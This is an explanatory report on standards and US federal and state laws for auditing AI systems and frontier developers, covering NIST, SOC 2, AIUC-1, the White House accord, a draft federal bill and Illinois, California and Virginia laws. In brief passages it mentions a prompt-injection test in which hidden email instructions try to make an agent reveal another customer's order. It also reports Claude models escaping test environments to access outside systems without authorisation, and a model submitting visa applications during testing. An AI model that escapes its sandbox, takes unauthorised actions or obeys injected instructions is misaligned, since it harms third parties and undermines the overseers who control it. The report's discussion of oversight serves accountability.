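An auditor can still use the framework as a starting point. Richard Jackson of EY told the Journal of Accountancy that auditors look to frameworks such as NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001 but need to supplement them. For the retailer, an auditor might turn the fairness outcome into a checkable rule that staff must calculate the ratio monthly for every job with at least 50 applicants and investigate any result below 0.80. But another auditor might choose 200 applicants and 0.70, and the two reports would not be comparable even though both cited NIST.

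In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST says a revised version is in progress. The instruction doesn't mention bias or fairness by name, so it is unclear whether the framework's fairness outcome will stay as it is. Until the revision is published, an auditor who uses the framework should state which version they used.

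NIST is also working on narrower documents that may be easier to audit against. One is a profile on AI and cybersecurity, which was still a preliminary draft when the agency scheduled a workshop on it for January 2026. Another is a set of "control overlays" that adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to AI. These documents would help an auditor check whether someone could steal the vendor's model, but not whether the model treats women fairly.

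### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on the controls of a company that handles other businesses' data, such as a cloud provider. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The accountant gives an opinion and does not issue a certificate.

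SOC 2 has all three kinds of standard. The Trust Services Criteria set out what the controls must achieve, the AICPA's attestation standards govern the work, and licensing, ethics rules and reviews by other firms apply to the accountants. This set is more complete than anything specific to AI, but it concerns the handling of data. The hiring software could keep every CV secure and be available day and night and still give women unfairly low scores. *AI Accuracy*, published by the accounting firm Sensiba, says that SOC reports cannot independently validate accuracy or deal with bias.

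Sensiba offers an "agreed-upon procedures" report instead. The client and the accountant agree on specific tests, such as scoring 500 CVs twice and counting the mismatches, and the accountant reports the count without giving an overall opinion. Such a report can be very informative about the chosen tests, but readers have to decide for themselves whether those were the right tests and whether, say, 12 mismatches are too many.

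Auditors disagree about which parts of AI they can give assurance on. In an April 2026 statement quoted by the online guide State of AI, the audit firm Linford & Co. says auditors can give reasonable assurance on the controls around AI but not on its output. This is nearly the opposite of Compact's division, and equally sweeping. An auditor can establish a pass ratio with considerable confidence if the version, the applications and the formula are fixed, but that confidence would not extend to everything a chatbot might say later.

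The AICPA is now updating its SOC 2 criteria. According to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, the October draft adds "points of focus" on topics including AI governance, model monitoring, manipulated prompts, poisoned training data and automated decisions. Under the current criteria, the company and accountant consider points of focus, but these are not separate requirements. If the new ones work the same way, they will prompt better questions without setting pass marks. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the updated criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reported that in November the AICPA also proposed changes to how companies must describe their systems in SOC 2 reports.

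Some SOC 2 reports are poor even though SOC 2 has all three kinds of standard. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, members of the AICPA's working group complain about software companies that promise results in weeks or even hours and pass the work on to small accounting firms. One member describes reports that are identical apart from the client's logo. The people quoted compete with these firms and give no figures, so the article doesn't establish how common bad reports are. It suggests that price competition can weaken an established standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers also compete for clients who pay them.

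### AIUC-1 and quarterly retesting

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification against AIUC-1, including new tests every quarter. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells these services, says in *Schellman CEO* that the offering is a promising step but that better methods cannot make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence.

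AIUC-1, launched by AIUC in 2025, has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to Schellman, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while the audit firm gathers evidence and writes the report. The tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. For example, a tester might send a customer-service agent an email with hidden instructions to reveal someone else's order. The whole process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents. The certificate is valid for 12 months if the agent is tested at least every three months.

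Quarterly testing of the product by an outsider fills a gap, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require this. It also limits how long a bad update can go unnoticed, though one released the day after a test could still run for nearly three months.

The main worry is AIUC's independence. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, answer to outside accreditation bodies.

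AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This is a fair argument for harms that lead to claims, such as refunds to the wrong customers, but a much weaker one for harms that nobody notices. An applicant may never find out that an agent unfairly rejected them, and then the insurer pays nothing.

Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit, and that a company can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. His advice also applies when a company has several credentials. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced in May that it had added AIUC-1 certification to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and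 SOC 2 Type II report. Each of the three has its own scope, so a customer would need to check that all of them cover the product it plans to buy.

| Document | What it covers | Kind of standard | Certification | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Criteria | Yes, for three years with yearly surveillance | Pass marks and compulsory outside tests of the AI |
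| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | Auditor requirements, with some audit method | No, but these bodies can get accreditation | Anything specific to AI |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditor requirements | No, but accreditation bodies can use it | Criteria for the AI itself |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Outcomes for managing AI risk | Criteria | No | Pass marks, binding force and a finished revision |
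| AICPA attestation standards | How accountants examine and report on a subject | Audit method | No | Test methods specific to AI |
| SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria | Controls over systems and data | Criteria | No, an accountant gives an opinion | Fairness and accuracy of AI; the AI additions are still a draft |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and behaviour of AI agents | Criteria, with compulsory tests | Yes, for 12 months with quarterly tests | Outside accreditation and a definition of "AI agent" |

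## Does the United States have a national standard for AI audits?

As of early December 2026, the United States had no binding federal standard for AI audits, and no federal law required the companies that train the most capable models to hire an auditor. NIST's risk framework is voluntary and, as explained above, hard to audit against. The government also does some testing of models, six companies have made promises to the White House, and a draft bill would make audits compulsory.

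### Government testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. Its staff test models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks, usually under voluntary agreements with the developers. They also write voluntary guidance.

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give national security agencies access to the models that are best at hacking for up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the review is voluntary and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. If the agencies found that a new model could break into hospital networks, they could warn the developer, but the order wouldn't let them stop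 the release.

The agencies' testing is evaluation rather than auditing, but it could be very good because the agencies may have classified knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers that no private auditor has.

### What the White House accord asks of auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, involves outside auditors. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models but did not sign.

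*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks in the two-page accord. If a rule says, for example, that a model must not get onto the internet during testing, the first layer is the rule itself and the software that enforces it and raises an alarm. The second is an internal team that checks whether the alarm works and whether staff fix the problems it reveals. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with them.

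The example is realistic. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

Desai, whose firm might gain from stricter rules, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to make the outside assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

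The accord also leaves the criteria largely to the companies, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does. A developer that tolerates one escape from its test environment each year and a developer that tolerates none could both have controls that work as intended.

The original accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

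Oddly, these deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably check. An auditor that starts on 31 December might be tempted to help write those standards in January. If it did, it would be auditing its own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

A company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which calls the accord "nonbinding". Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president, on the day of the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

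The companies may still feel some pressure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Around the time of its first meeting in October, the task force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

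The task force might also produce a standard without waiting for Congress. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. This could be much faster than legislation, but American accountants also largely regulated their own auditing before Enron collapsed.

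### How one company is carrying out its promise

Anthropic has gone further than the accord's wording requires. About two weeks after the signing, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

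Evaluators had already asked for firmer conditions. Eleven days before the accord, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings and the access they had. They said no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. They also wanted each developer to admit evaluators from several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

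Accenture may not meet the condition on other business, because it is also a commercial partner of Anthropic. That depends on what counts as "significant", which the accord does not define. Another signatory could hire a consultant for two weeks, hand over a folder of policies, and claim to have kept the same promise as Anthropic.

### The draft Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a much stricter system in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Their discussion draft is dated 2 June, the same day as the executive order, and has no bill number. Neither it nor the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, had become law by early December.

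The audit duty in the draft applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that CAISI has licensed to audit developers, within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that.

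The IVO would check whether the developer obeys the law and follows its own framework. It would also judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer could not pass by promising very little.

The draft has few details on qualifications and mentions no degree, exam or number of years' experience. CAISI's director would set the "qualifications, conflict-of-interest requirements, and standards of practice" for IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan with its proposed tests and methods, and the director would have to find every part of the plan adequate before granting a licence. The IVO's lead partner would sign each report and certify that the IVO "was qualified to conduct the audit and assessment". The director would also set minimum requirements for the audits, but IVOs could use different methods beyond those minimums.

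IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and audit their own staff and leaders "to ensure adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". That independence may be hard to achieve when developers hire the IVOs. The draft does not limit the share of an IVO's income that may come from one client, though CAISI could add a limit.

The clause on access is stronger. A developer must give its IVO "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules, but only if they are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access. A developer that refuses access could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

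### When is a risk acceptable?

Unlike the accord, the draft has a criterion for the safety of models. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the developer's control.

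Suppose an IVO estimates that a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. On a simple reading, the model passes because its benefits exceed the expected damage of $10 billion, even though a 10% chance of such a disaster would horrify most people. A second IVO that agreed about the risk but expected only $8 billion in benefits would fail the same model with the same safeguards.

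The IVO would therefore need to forecast a model's economic value as well as test its safety, and the developer would have a strong incentive to give a high estimate. The draft would let the Commerce Department write rules on thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risk, which could narrow the disagreement. Until the department wrote them, this criterion would be much looser than the 80% rule for hiring tools.

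### Who would see the reports, and who could sue

IVOs would send their full reports to CAISI, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. CAISI would publish periodic summaries of the combined findings, so a hospital choosing between two companies' models might learn that some developers had weak security but not which ones. Keeping the full reports confidential would protect secrets that could help an attacker, but it would leave customers with little to rely on.

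The draft would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had audited caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue, even if the IVO had lied. Without some protection, auditors might refuse the work or be unable to buy insurance, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But this much protection removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful. CAISI could still revoke the licence of an IVO if models it had audited turned out not to be safe enough.

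The timetable is also tight. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish CAISI under the new law and another three months to appoint its director. In the worst case, that would leave about seven months to write the licensing rules and license the first IVOs before developers had to retain one. The audit requirement would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, which would allow only about four rounds of half-yearly audits.

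| | Who does the checking | Compulsory? | Criteria | Rules on who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | CAISI and national security agencies | No | The agencies' own tests | None needed, since officials do the work |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires | No | Mostly the company's own controls | None |
| Draft Great American AI Act | A licensed IVO that the company hires | Yes, for large frontier developers, if Congress passes it | The law, the company's framework, and benefits weighed against catastrophic risk | CAISI would write them |

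### Should federal law replace state rules?

The draft would also stop states from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still enforce laws of general application and rules that apply once a model is in use. Illinois's audit law for frontier developers and parts of California's transparency law would be at risk, though lawyers could dispute where development ends and use begins.

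There is a good case for a single federal system. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so it makes little sense for several states to order separate audits of the same safeguards under different rules. Qualified auditors are scarce, and duplicate audits would waste their time. CAISI can draw on the intelligence agencies, which a state regulator generally cannot, and the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Federal audits would take place twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois. State attorneys general who opted in could still sue developers that broke the federal law.

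One argument against the federal proposal is that it could temporarily reduce oversight, because state laws already exist and the federal one doesn't. The ban on state rules seems to take effect as soon as the law passes, while developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and retain an IVO. If CAISI wrote weak rules or licensed weak auditors, no state could compensate by requiring better audits. States can also try different approaches and learn from one another's mistakes, which is useful when nobody is sure how to audit these companies.

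The ban is also much broader than the audit duty, because it covers the development of any AI model, while only the largest developers would need an IVO. It would probably not affect New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, which concern tools in use. But it would probably block a state law requiring a small vendor to check its training data for bias, and no federal audit would replace that check. A ban would be easier to justify if it covered only large frontier developers and began only when their federal audits did.

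## What do American state laws require of AI auditors?

Illinois requires the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but has few rules about who the auditor may be. Two California laws set more detailed rules for AI auditors, but neither requires anyone to hire one. Virginia has only ordered a study.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Illinois legislators largely modelled it on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make large developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Neither of those laws requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois audit duty has "no analog" in either state. (New York City's bias audits come from a separate city law on hiring tools.)

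According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general. Legislators dropped this requirement before the bill became law. A developer that ignores its published framework still violates SB 53, but the state has to learn of the violation another way, such as from an employee.

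OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, although they are among the companies that would need the audits.

### Which companies need an audit in Illinois?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, the same thresholds as in the draft federal bill. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The vendor of the hiring software would fall far short of both thresholds.

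The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Suppose a startup trains a large enough model in 2027, when its revenue is $450 million, and its revenue grows to $600 million in 2028. It would qualify on 1 January 2029 and have to hire auditors from 1 April that year.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The duty to publish and follow a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little to examine until later that year. The public might not see a report until late 2028 or 2029.

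### What does the Illinois auditor check?

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models its own staff use.

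Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards to any model that scores above 40%. A new model scores 55%. The auditor would look for the test records, check whether the developer added the safeguards before release, and compare the developer's published summary with the records.

But the Act doesn't specify where the threshold should be. If the developer had set it at 90%, it could have released the same model without the extra safeguards and still complied. Under the federal draft, the auditor would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which leaves some room for criticism, but it mainly judges the developer against the developer's own promises.

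Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. The audit therefore covers such statements too. If the chief executive told a conference that the 55% model posed no serious danger, the auditor would have to consider whether that was true.

Other sections of the Act require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers. The audit doesn't cover these duties directly, though an auditor might notice a late incident report because the framework must explain how the developer responds to incidents. The Act would also let developers comply by following an equivalent federal law. Oddly, it seems to require that law to include audits of incident reporting, which Illinois's own audits leave out.

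### Which auditing standards apply?

In the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it does not define this phrase or name any standards.

American accountants already use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the AICPA's rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules would help an auditor check whether a company's sales are real, but they contain no method for testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The AICPA's attestation standards would fit better because they apply to many subjects, including compliance with a law, but the Act doesn't mention them. A court might instead give "generally accepted" its ordinary meaning and look for standards that most auditors of frontier AI accept. There are so few of these auditors that no such standards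 may exist yet.

On any of these readings, the auditor has to choose how to test the model. Suppose another model scores 30%, below the developer's threshold of 40%. One auditor confirms that staff ran the test described in the framework and recorded the score correctly. A second auditor worries that the model scored low only because it refused to answer many of the questions. This auditor obtains a version trained not to refuse, spends two weeks trying better prompts, and gets a score of 60%. Both auditors could claim to have followed generally accepted standards, since no such standard specifies how much effort an auditor must make to get dangerous answers from a model.

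The wording of the conclusion is also vague. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", but the Act doesn't say how to decide. A developer that ran the promised test on 11 of the 12 models it released might seem to have substantially complied, but probably not if the model it skipped was the most capable. The Act also doesn't say whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance, so one auditor could do much less work than another and still meet the requirement.

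The phrase has some value. Any recognised auditing standard requires planning, sufficient evidence and a record of the work, so an auditor who signed the report after only an hour's interview with the head of safety would clearly violate it. The wording also lets auditors adopt better methods without waiting for legislators to amend the Act. But the Act doesn't make any agency responsible for deciding which methods are good enough. The attorney general could raise the question in a lawsuit, and the state emergency management agency can recommend changes to the Act in a yearly report, the first due by 1 January 2029.

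### Who may do the audit?

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that in May 2026 John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added rules on who could audit and what audits should include. A week after Curran's complaint, Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet still objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

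An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, so Curran's neighbour would probably no longer qualify. But there is no licence, exam or register, and no official approves the choice of auditor. The developer decides who is competent, though the attorney general could challenge that decision afterwards.

A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. For example, OpenAI could not hire a firm that owned OpenAI shares or one in which OpenAI had invested. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

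The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a large consulting contract or a commercial partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. It also doesn't expressly forbid auditors from checking their own work, or limit how much of their income may come from one client. A firm that helped write a developer's framework in 2027 might therefore try to audit it in 2028. An express ban would have been safer, although the attorney general could argue that such an audit isn't "independent", and an accountant's code of ethics would probably forbid it.

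### What can the auditor see?

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer published under the Act. To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and keep them confidential. It may also restrict note-taking and the copying, retention or removal of materials.

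These limits are reasonable for a document that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards. But auditing standards require auditors to record the evidence behind their conclusions, which would be hard for an auditor who had to read thousands of pages of test results in a locked room and leave without notes. The Illinois law doesn't require restrictions to be "narrowly tailored", as the federal draft would.

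The Illinois law mentions only "materials", while the federal draft also lists personnel and systems. An auditor in Illinois could argue that access to the model is reasonably necessary for checking claims about it, but a developer could reply that the law entitles the auditor only to documents.

### The report and the penalties

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
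- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible and whether they have enough authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
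- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The developer chooses what to redact. It may remove information as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but in general it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

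Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the developer must also give the audit report to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. Under the enacted text, however, the developer sends them only the redacted copy and may keep its redactions even if officials ask for the report. Another clause exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

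The developer can write the public summary itself, and the auditor doesn't have to confirm that it is fair, a step that Brundage and colleagues propose. A summary that hid a serious failure might still violate the ban on misleading statements.

A developer that fails to get an audit, publish the report or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company that just passes the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may worry it more than the fine.

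The Act's penalties do not mention obstructing an auditor, so the attorney general would have to argue that an obstructed audit was not the audit the Act requires. The Act also has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

Breaking the framework is a violation, so an honest auditor may give the attorney general the evidence for a case against the auditor's client. This gives the developer a good reason to want a lenient auditor, and the Act lets the developer choose who audits it.

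### California's voluntary system

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating AI auditors as IVOs, the term the federal draft also uses for licensed auditors. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge market rates, but its pay may not depend on its findings.

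The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Possible grounds include false statements in an audit report, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO will have to send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

The law explicitly doesn't require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

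A company might hire an IVO to reassure customers, but the legal benefit is now small. SB 813 originally would have let a developer facing an injury lawsuit defend itself by showing that a state-approved body had certified its AI. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is better for victims, because a weak certificate can't defeat their claims, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer for an audit.

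### What California removed from SB 813

Readers need to check which version of SB 813 a source describes. The legislation tracker GovBuddy, for example, prints the enacted text below a summary that refers to a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which the law doesn't create.

The June 2026 version did include a commission. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have had seven members, including representatives of AI businesses, workers and the state accountancy board. It would have written a minimum compliance standard, setting out what an AI system needed to do to satisfy state law, and an advanced safety standard for systems that went well beyond this. For hiring software, the minimum standard might have included a test for unlawful differences in pass rates, and the advanced one might have added regular retesting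 after release.

Under the enacted law, the agency must consider standards written by others, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. California therefore dropped its planned criteria for AI and kept only the planned requirements for auditors. Two designated IVOs could test the same hiring software differently and reach opposite conclusions.

The California Chamber of Commerce had reasonably objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee suggested that the commission could use working groups to draft individual standards. The enacted law has working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it does not require anyone to turn their findings into a standard.

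Legislators also changed what counts as an audit. Under the June version, an auditor would have checked whether an AI system complied with state law. Under the enacted text, a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply. An auditor of the hiring software would now check whether the vendor has working procedures to prevent unlawful discrimination, rather than whether the software unlawfully discriminates. As the warehouse example showed, a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still miss a large gap between men and women.

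### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, signed on the same day, is stricter than SB 813. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The enacted text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Registering seems fairly easy. An auditor must pay a fee, list any certifications it holds, describe its services in up to 500 words, and submit a procedure that states which standards it uses and its basis for any claims of accuracy. There is no exam or minimum experience. Someone without the necessary skills might well get onto the register, but would break the law by doing an audit.

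Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This wording makes it clearer than the Illinois wording does that there may be none. In that case, an auditor would have to choose a method without them, but must still document the basis for its results and keep the records for at least ten years.

The rules on independence are more specific than those in Illinois. Auditors may not evaluate a system or control that they helped to design or run. A firm may not assign someone to an audit if they worked on its subject for the auditee in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from joining the auditee for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not. Auditors can therefore seek a job with the company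 as soon as the audit ends, and those who hope to do so may be reluctant to displease it.

The report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. If a vendor refused to provide its version history, for example, the auditor would have to disclose this. Illinois requires only a description of what the auditor reviewed, so a reader would have to work out what was missing.

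Licensed accountants still have to register, but they can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, as long as the report covers the required subjects. The California Board of Accountancy would investigate complaints against them. This arrangement avoids giving accountants two overlapping sets of rules, but it relies on their general duty of competence to ensure that they know enough about AI.

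Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, refer the case to the attorney general, and remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. Removal could be a severe punishment, since the auditor could no longer sell covered audits. Audit firms may not retaliate against employees who report violations.

The law is somewhat unclear about which work it covers. A red team that tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice may not be assessing internal controls, and an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit may not concern compliance with state law. But the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, so on a literal reading it might even apply to a vendor's own quality team. The agency has the power to clarify this in regulations.

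For now, California is regulating a service that neither of these laws requires anyone to buy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". That may be true of legislation, but Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028. Developers covered by Illinois's law may also have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any IVOs.

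### Virginia's study

The original version of Virginia's HB 797 would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for IVO licences, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB797* (2026). Legislators reduced the bill to a study before the governor approved it on 8 April 2026.

The enacted version, in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must look at existing standards, ways of testing whether safeguards work, other states' practices and the cost. If it recommends a framework, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, a companion act, sets a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the report.

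Virginia set aside $25,000 for this study, according to the General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That might pay for a few weeks of expert help. The study is also fairly narrow. It concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, so it might not cover harms such as a hiring tool unfairly rejecting women.

| State and law | Who needs an audit | Against what | By whom | From when |
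|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the developer in it | 1 January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | For voluntary covered audits, the controls a company needs to comply with state law | A registered auditor; using a designated IVO is optional | IVO criteria due by 1 January 2028; compulsory registration from 1 January 2029 |
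| California, SB 53 | Nobody | No audit criteria | No auditor required | No audit date |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit criteria | No auditor required | No audit date |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Nobody | No criteria yet | Possibly licensed IVOs, if legislators act on the study | No audit date; study due by 1 November 2026 |

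## How does the European Union have AI checked against standards?

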